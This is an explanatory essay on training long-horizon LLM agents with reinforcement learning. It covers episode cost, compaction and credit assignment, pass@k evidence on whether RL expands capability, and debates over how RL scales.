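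The horizon also measures performance on a test, and a model can pass test tasks longer than those it trained on. In the earlier example, an agent that slips at 0.69% of its steps passes half of its 100-step tasks. If training on those tasks cuts the slip rate to 0.069%, and the lower rate holds throughout longer tasks, the agent will pass half of its 1,000-step tasks. Its horizon then grows tenfold while its training episodes stay the same length.

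### Why long episodes are expensive

An agent must see the result of each step before taking the next, so extra GPUs let developers run more attempts at once but do much less to shorten any one attempt. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) notes that running time grows linearly with the number of steps, even in systems that can take hundreds of them. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generating attempts took 81.8% of the total running time in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training.

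Memory also becomes a problem because the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. *WAR* (2026) reports that these results can take up tens of gigabytes for a single long attempt. The system may then have to run fewer attempts at once, or interrupt some and recompute their stored results later.

Tools add waiting time that a faster model can't remove. If an agent runs a two-minute test suite 50 times, the episode takes at least 100 minutes.

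Long episodes also give the environment more chances to break. If a sandbox, the isolated computer an agent works on, crashes at 0.1% of steps, about 26% of 300-step attempts will be lost, and fewer than 1% of groups of 16 attempts will be complete. *GLM-5* (2026) excludes crashed attempts and fills the gaps in a group by repeating valid ones, but only if more than half of the group is valid. Otherwise, it drops the whole group.

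Attempts at the same task can finish hours apart, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest one in each group. In the 122-billion-parameter Qwen runs, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest in each group of 16 took 2.96 hours on average. In nearly 10% of groups, the slowest took at least four hours.

SAO avoids this by making a single attempt at each task. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) does the same without a critic, by comparing rewards across the different tasks in a batch. This comparison doesn't separate the agent's skill from the task's difficulty. If half the batch passes, a failure at a nearly impossible task gets the same advantage, −0.5, as a failure at an easy one.

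### Stale data in asynchronous training

*Asynchronous* training reduces the idle time by having some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model on finished ones. But by the time a long attempt ends, the model has changed, and different versions of it may have generated different parts of the attempt.

To handle this, GLM-5's developers ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since an earlier version of the model wrote them. They also discard an entire attempt if its oldest part comes from a version too many updates behind.

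Discarding old attempts mostly removes long ones. Suppose the model is updated every 30 minutes and training discards attempts that are more than four updates old. A 90-minute attempt is three updates old when it ends, so it counts, but a three-hour attempt is six updates old and is discarded even if it passed. The agent would therefore get no direct reward for persisting beyond about two hours.

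Wang and colleagues control staleness by limiting how many attempts they start in advance. In one setting, they send new weights after every three updates to the machines that generate attempts. The attempts used in those three updates are zero, one and two updates behind, or one on average. Starting half a batch early adds another half an update, for an average of 1.5.

They also move GPUs from generation to training as attempts finish. With the flagship model, 48 updates took 75 hours this way, compared with 135 hours when each GPU had a fixed role and 91 hours when all the GPUs switched roles together. The training scores were similar, so this method saved time rather than improving learning per update.

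### What a fixed token budget buys

Suppose developers can process 15.36 billion tokens in a training run and use 512 episodes per update (32 tasks with 16 attempts each). That token total is realistic, since the Qwen 3.8 run processed about 17 billion tokens over its 48 updates if it used the same batch size throughout.

| | 30,000 tokens per episode | 1,000,000 tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
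| Episodes in the budget | 512,000 | 15,360 |
| Updates, at 512 episodes each | 1,000 | 30 |
| Episodes per update, if there are 1,000 updates | 512 | About 15 |
| Updates, if the batch grows in proportion to length | 1,000 | 0.9 |

With the longer episodes, the developers get 30 updates instead of 1,000. They could keep all 1,000 updates by shrinking the batch, but then each update would have too few episodes to fill one group of 16. With pass-or-fail rewards, the maximum total information about success also falls from 512,000 bits to 15,360.

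The last row is the pessimistic case, in which noise grows in proportion to length while the signal stays the same. The longer episodes then need a batch of about 17,000 for an equally reliable update, which is more than the whole budget. If longer tasks contain more to learn, as in the HalfCheetah experiments, the batch wouldn't have to grow as much.

Token count is an imperfect measure of how long an episode takes to run, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. An episode of a million tokens that consists mostly of log files may take less time than an episode of half a million tokens that the model wrote itself.

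### How compaction splits an episode

*Context compaction* lets an episode run longer than the context window. In Li and colleagues' version, when fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the agent is instructed to summarize the original goal, the actions so far, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. It then continues with the summary and its two most recent turns in place of the full history. The agent can compact its context up to three times, so a window of 80,000 tokens allows up to 320,000 in total.

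For training, the longest episodes become seven segments, four of work and three of summaries. All seven share a single reward, which comes at the end of the episode.

Methods based on GRPO give every segment the advantage of the whole attempt. Yin and colleagues start from this rule before adjusting the credit for individual turns, and *ECHO* (2026) also computes a single advantage per attempt. Under this rule, splitting an episode into segments doesn't make credit assignment better or worse, because each step gets the same advantage as it would in one long context.

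However, averaging over segments can weight them wrongly. An episode with seven segments counts seven times as much as an episode with one, although each episode supplies only one result, and a summary of a few hundred tokens counts as much as a long stretch of work. Li and colleagues therefore give every token equal weight. With this change, training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.8% to 66.4%. Without it, the score after training was 60.0%.

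Wang and colleagues give each attempt equal weight instead. Their agents hand work to sub-agents, so one attempt can branch into many histories. The researchers train on at most five histories per attempt, prioritizing the main agent's work, and count any shared text only once.

A critic adds a problem of timing. If the algorithm calculates advantages separately for each segment and places the final reward at the end of every one, the hidden tests seem to run right after the first summary. Early steps then get too much credit for a result that came much later. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the advantages in each segment by

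λ^(number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments)

Suppose an agent writes 60,000 tokens, not counting summaries, in three equal segments. Applied to the whole episode with α = 1.5, the length-adaptive formula gives λ = 1 − 1/90,000. This multiplies the first segment's advantages by 0.64, the second's by 0.80 and the third's by 1.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an approximation. Unlike exact GAE, it also shrinks the credit for a step's own change in the critic's prediction, so a good edit in the first segment keeps just 64% of that credit even if the critic recognizes its value immediately. The correction still seems to help, since removing it lowered the score from 66.4% to 63.0%, a difference of about seven of the 200 test problems. Each score averages three evaluations, which don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

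The content of the summary is important. When Li and colleagues kept the same agent but had different models write its summaries, its score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. The agent may repeat a failed edit if the summary doesn't mention that it failed, or keep working on the wrong thing if the summary misstates the goal.

Outcome rewards can improve the summaries. Training GLM-4.5-Air on its summary tokens as well as its work raised its score from 64.5% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.7% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The summaries became longer and more detailed during this training, but became shorter when training excluded their tokens.

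Compaction can also make an agent look more persistent than it is. *ECHO* reports that summarizing during training led to more turns and longer responses in search tasks. Some of those extra turns may repeat work that the summary left out. In Li and colleagues' coding tasks, the agent with trained summaries made fewer tool calls and solved more problems than it did before training.

### Do skills from short episodes carry over?

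The same experiments offer a partial test of whether short training prepares an agent for longer work. Li and colleagues also trained both models without compaction, so that every episode ended when its first context was full. They then allowed compaction in the test, with these results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 59.8% |
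| Trained in a single context | 48.2% | 62.5% |
| Trained with compaction | 56.0% | 66.4% |

Training in a single context raised the larger model's score on longer episodes with compaction but slightly lowered the smaller model's. Without compaction, the smaller model's score rose from 47.3% to 52.5%. The pattern was the same on Terminal-Bench, where the larger model gained 2.3 points and the smaller one lost 1.1.

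Length may not be the main reason, because the longer episodes also contained summaries, which the agent had never seen in training. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air in one context of 160,000 tokens. It scored 64.0% in a context of that size and 62.8% with compaction. The agent trained with compaction scored 66.4% with it and 61.8% in the long context. Each agent did better in the format it had trained on, which suggests that an unfamiliar format causes part of the loss.

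Other evidence is mixed. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models and found that standard GRPO brought little improvement, and sometimes a decline, on long-context tasks unlike those in training. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), an existing agent's score rose by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, both of which require many searches, after 50 updates of training on reasoning over long documents. The paper calls this result preliminary, and it concerns reading long texts more than acting over many steps. The 20 Questions agent that kept asking useful questions past its training limit is more relevant to acting over many steps, but its task was much simpler than repairing software.

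A better test would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same number of tokens, one with a limit of 50 turns and the other with a limit of 300, and compare them on tasks that need 300 turns. The agent with the lower limit would get about six times as many episodes if both used all their turns, so it could well be better at learning habits such as not quitting. It would be at a disadvantage on anything that only comes up late in a task. For example, an agent whose attempts always fit in one context never has to write a summary, so it can't learn from the reward how to write a good one.

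## What pretraining supplies and what reinforcement learning adds

A coding agent's model is pretrained on a lot of text in which people hit an error and try something else. Some of the agent's persistence may therefore come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable. This matters for credit assignment because reinforcing a behaviour the model already shows probably takes much less information than building one from nothing.

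Researchers can separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning in three ways. They can count how many tasks a model solves within a given number of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. They can train small models from scratch on data they control. Or they can test an agent after each stage of its training.

### Success within k attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the usual estimate is

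pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two passes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, while a high pass@k at large k means only that a solution is somewhere within its reach.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 without enabling the agent to solve new problems. Suppose 90% of the bugs in a project are in the parser and 10% are in the cache, and both kinds have the same symptoms. The agent can repair either kind, but it can't tell them apart, so before training it works on each component half the time. Working on the parser earns the outcome reward more often, so after training the agent chooses it 99% of the time.

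| Attempts | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.3% |

The agent does far better than before training when it gets one attempt at a task, but worse when it gets ten. It has learned nothing about how to repair either kind of bug.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run,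 training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Over hundreds of attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The programming results looked much the same, and it is very hard to pass a program's tests by guessing.

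Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by measuring how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On problems like those in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. So PPO's critic made little difference to how reliably the trained model could solve in one attempt what the base model could solve within 256, at least for single answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the model could solve. The pass@k of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model's as k increased.

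One reply is that these training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 method, extends reinforcement learning to thousands of updates, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites it as evidence that reasoning can keep improving for that long. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), the ProRL paper claims that prolonged training can itself extend what a model can solve.

More updates eventually stop helping, however. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had already stopped improving. With 16 attempts per problem, the model's mathematics score was 62.08 after 225 more updates and 62.02 after 535. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 63.03 in about 98 hours, less time than the 134 hours the 535 updates took.

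Larger groups of attempts are much more likely to contain a rare success. At a pass rate of 1%, every attempt fails 85% of the time in a group of 16, but 0.6% of the time in a group of 512. However, a one-point gain doesn't prove that the model can solve new kinds of problem.

### Reliability over many steps

On long tasks, it's harder to separate what an agent can reach from what it does reliably. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the length of task that the agent completes with probability s:

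H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 100-step tasks completed | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising the agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete, although a test of single steps would hardly detect the change.

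An agent that gets 90% of its steps right would need about 38,000 attempts on average to complete a 100-step task once, and its pass@128 is 0.3%. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, its pass@128 is practically 100%. Judged by pass@128, the agent has gained a new capability, even though it already usually took the correct action at each step. Reinforcement learning could therefore narrow the range of single-answer problems a model can solve while appearing to widen the range of long agent tasks it can complete.

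Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by removing the need for planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to every word. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

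Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by editing the transcripts. When they corrected all the earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the transcript was part of the problem. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell further with each increase in the number of errors. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger models showed it too. It resembles what happened in the goal-drift experiments, where agents seemed to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour.

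In models trained to reason before answering, earlier mistakes didn't cause this decline. These models could also carry out many more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce such models, so it may have helped. But R1 also writes much more text before it answers, and Sinha and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better habits and how much from the extra text.

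### Agents that act over many turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared a 7-billion-parameter search agent before and after GRPO training on 200 questions. The 100 test questions each needed two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then that person's nationality. The trained agent did slightly worse than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but within 64 attempts it solved 81 questions and the base model 77.

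This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent could do. The evidence is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, each solved three that the other missed. Chance alone will produce some differences like these. If both agents pass a question 1% of the time, each has only a 47% chance of solving it within 64 attempts.

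A comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives somewhat stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert transcripts for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 test questions. The GRPO agent solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Imitation also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained copy averaged about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO agent.

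In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found larger differences between trained agents and their base models on longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to cross a grid full of holes (FrozenLake), revise programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), call software tools (BFCL) and query databases (InterCode-SQL). The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This held for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, and also on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

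The lead depended on how many turns the agents had. These are the success rates within eight attempts for the 4-billion-parameter model, which could always see how many turns remained:

| Task and full turn limit | Base, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
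| BFCL, 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible. An agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with a single submission, but with so few turns the trained agent had no advantage on those tasks either. Its training helped only when it had more turns.

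Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to take the trained agent's actions on Terminal-Bench. On average, it gave those actions a log-probability of −12.20, compared with −10.25 for its own. A typical action of the trained agent was therefore about seven times less probable under the base model than one of the base model's own. This difference is unremarkable for one action but compounds to an enormous factor over 20 or 30. Some of it may only be wording, since the same command can often be written in several ways. Still, the result fits the example with 90% accuracy per step, in which the base model can produce every step but almost never the whole sequence.

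### Two agents in the same half-finished state

For FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, Zhu and colleagues also gave the models from before and after training the same unfinished attempts, sampled 16 next actions from each model, and compared the actions' average quality. They then repeated the test just after a deliberate mistake.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained agent acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
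| States after a mistake where the trained agent acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Base model's success when continuing after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained agent's success when continuing after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |

After GRPO training on final outcomes alone, the agent was no better at ordinary steps but clearly better at recovering from mistakes. This improvement is much more direct evidence than a rise in the number of searches that outcome rewards can teach persistence. It also fits the calculation that a habit useful at many steps is far easier to learn from a pass-or-fail reward than a single decision is. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the final reward rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097.

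An agent can succeed more often by recovering from more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Suppose it errs on 2% of its steps and recovers from half of those errors. Then 1% of its steps ruin the attempt, and it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it learns to recover from three quarters of its errors, only 0.5% of steps are ruinous, and it completes 61%. But recovering takes extra turns, which would explain why the trained agents lost their lead under tight limits.

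The test introduced the mistakes itself, through random moves away from the goal in FrozenLake and through a weaker model that damaged the program in DeepCoder-MT. An agent may find it harder to notice an error that follows from its own misunderstanding of the code.

The measures of step quality also count some things against the agent that its reward didn't. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues discounted the value of reaching the goal by 5% for every extra step, although the pass-or-fail reward didn't depend on speed. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each submission by the tests it passed, so a rough first draft counts as a poor step even if the agent submits it to get feedback and has nine submissions left.

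Varying the turn limit during training removed much of the weakness. In BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues gave each group of attempts a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, and otherwise trained with GRPO as before. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rose from 28.7% to 37.6% on FrozenLake and from 29.2% to 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT. On DeepCoder-MT, the average quality of its steps also stopped falling during training. Credit assignment within an attempt was as coarse as before, so noise can't have been the only reason for the poorer steps. The original agent, trained with plenty of turns, had little reason to avoid mistakes it could repair later.

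Finer credit had less consistent effects. On FrozenLake with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO and PPO reached about 38%, close to BudgetMix. On BFCL, they reached only 3.4% and 4.2%, compared with 2.5% for GRPO and 8.5% for GRPO with BudgetMix. FrozenLake suits GiGPO because different attempts often reach the same square.

### Small models with known training data

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so a skill that seems new after reinforcement learning may have been there already. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of operations it needed, and counted an answer as correct only if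 every intermediate step was right.

The model was pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On the kinds of problems the model had already seen, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' results. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen. The model could still solve some of those training problems within 128 attempts. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't bring these gains.

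This could explain why the studies of single answers disagree. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while Zhang and colleagues say that ProRL's gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models handled badly. The failure on very hard problems is also expected, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails.

Another experiment set the same arithmetic in different kinds of stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. For one kind of story, pretraining included only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied how common these were. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that kind of story. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

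The researchers also tested mid-training, in which the model continued to predict the next token, but on problems with 11 to 14 operations. With total computation held fixed, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on these problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the computation on reinforcement learning worked better. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on those hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models did.

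For a coding agent, this suggests that pretraining or mid-training has to teach the individual skills used in a long repair, such as reading an error message or undoing an edit, before outcome rewards can teach the agent to combine them. This suggestion extrapolates from very small models doing arithmetic in a single answer. The 1% threshold in particular may be quite different for a large model using tools.

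### Scores after each stage of training

Stage-by-stage scores come from real agents, but they're harder to interpret. For several of the agents described earlier, scores before and after the reinforcement-learning stage show how much that stage added:

| Starting model | Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, GRPO | ALFWorld | 4.1% | 71.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with the largest batch | Terminal tasks | 18.0 | 38.9 | 20.9 |
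| QwQ-32B (ASearcher) | GAIA | 43.7% | 58.7% | 15.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 66.4% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8, 2.4T | NL2RepoBench | 52.5% | 58.5% | 6.0 |

The gains were smaller for the larger models, which started with more of the necessary skill, but the tests and the amount of training differed too much to establish a rule. A starting score near zero can also mean that the model doesn't know the required format for its actions, and part of the gain on ALFWorld may come from learning that format. A "before" score can come from a model that has already had some reinforcement learning, as with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that ASearcher's developers started with.

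Crediting each stage with the gain made during it can also mislead. Imagine an agent that passes none of its tasks after pretraining, 5% after mid-training and 40% after reinforcement learning. Mid-training would get credit for 5 points and reinforcement learning for 35. But if the agent had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, every attempt would have failed and it would have learned nothing. To measure how much the stages depend on each other, developers have to train the agent again without one of them, as Zhang and colleagues did with their small models.

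### Do the gains come from longer outputs?

The results with turn limits resemble Toby Ord's claim about frontier models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs productively. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. At the same output length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from outputs about 30 times as long.

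Ord then used graphs that OpenAI published with its o1 model to compare the returns on computation for reinforcement learning and computation for each answer. The graphs show AIME scores as OpenAI increased each kind of computation separately by a factor of about 100.

- With 100 times the computation per answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%.
- With 100 times the training computation, it rose from about 33% to 66%.

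Scores rose roughly in a straight line with each tenfold increase in computation, but the training line was about half as steep. Moving from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases, or roughly 10,000 times the computation. At a gain of 33 points per factor of 100, it would take about 4,300 times the computation. At the rate in OpenAI's later graph for o3, which rose from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, it would take about 7,400 times.

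These gains took little extra computation at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of all training computation, a tenfold increase in it adds only about 9% to the total. Once it uses as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other developers were close to it. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before this kind of scaling became too expensive.

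*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs. It adds that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of computation per answer. Many of these tasks require more steps.

Epoch AI is less convinced by the factor of 10,000 because the slopes come from a handful of points on a few of OpenAI's graphs, and better training methods can change them. In smaller experiments that Epoch AI cites, one method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the training line for frontier models became twice as steep, 100 times the training computation would be worth as much as 100 times the computation per answer. The factor of 10,000 is therefore better treated as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models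 than as a general rule.

Results that once took long outputs also get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models.

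Ord's evidence comes mostly from mathematics, but his claim fits what Zhu and colleagues saw in agents. Extra output helps only if the model uses it well, for example by checking its work or trying another approach after a failure. Outcome rewards seem fairly good at teaching such habits. Longer output can therefore reflect what training taught, so subtracting its entire effect from the contribution of reinforcement learning would be a mistake.

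### What outsiders can't yet measure in frontier models

Researchers would need the version of a frontier model from just before reinforcement learning to repeat Zhu and colleagues' same-state test on it or to compare its pass@k before and after training. For closed models, only the developer has that version. Ord notes that developers often keep their training curves confidential, and that OpenAI first published its o1 graphs without numbers on the computation axis.

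The small experiments can't replace these tests. Zhang and colleagues' models had 100 million parameters, and Zhu and colleagues' agents had at most 8 billion and took at most 70 turns. If reinforcement learning now uses as much computation as pretraining at some companies, it may improve single decisions that these shorter training runs left unchanged. It could also narrow the range of approaches a model tries, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, without lowering the first-attempt scores that developers usually publish.

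METR's time horizons have kept rising since Ord wrote, but they don't show whether the growth comes from more accurate steps, better recovery from mistakes or longer attempts. Outsiders could test part of this by starting a new model and an older one from the same half-finished tasks, with the same limit on turns and tokens. If the new model's lead disappeared under a tight limit and returned under a loose one, that would match the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' small agents. The result still wouldn't show whether the improvement came from pretraining, mid-training or reinforcement learning.
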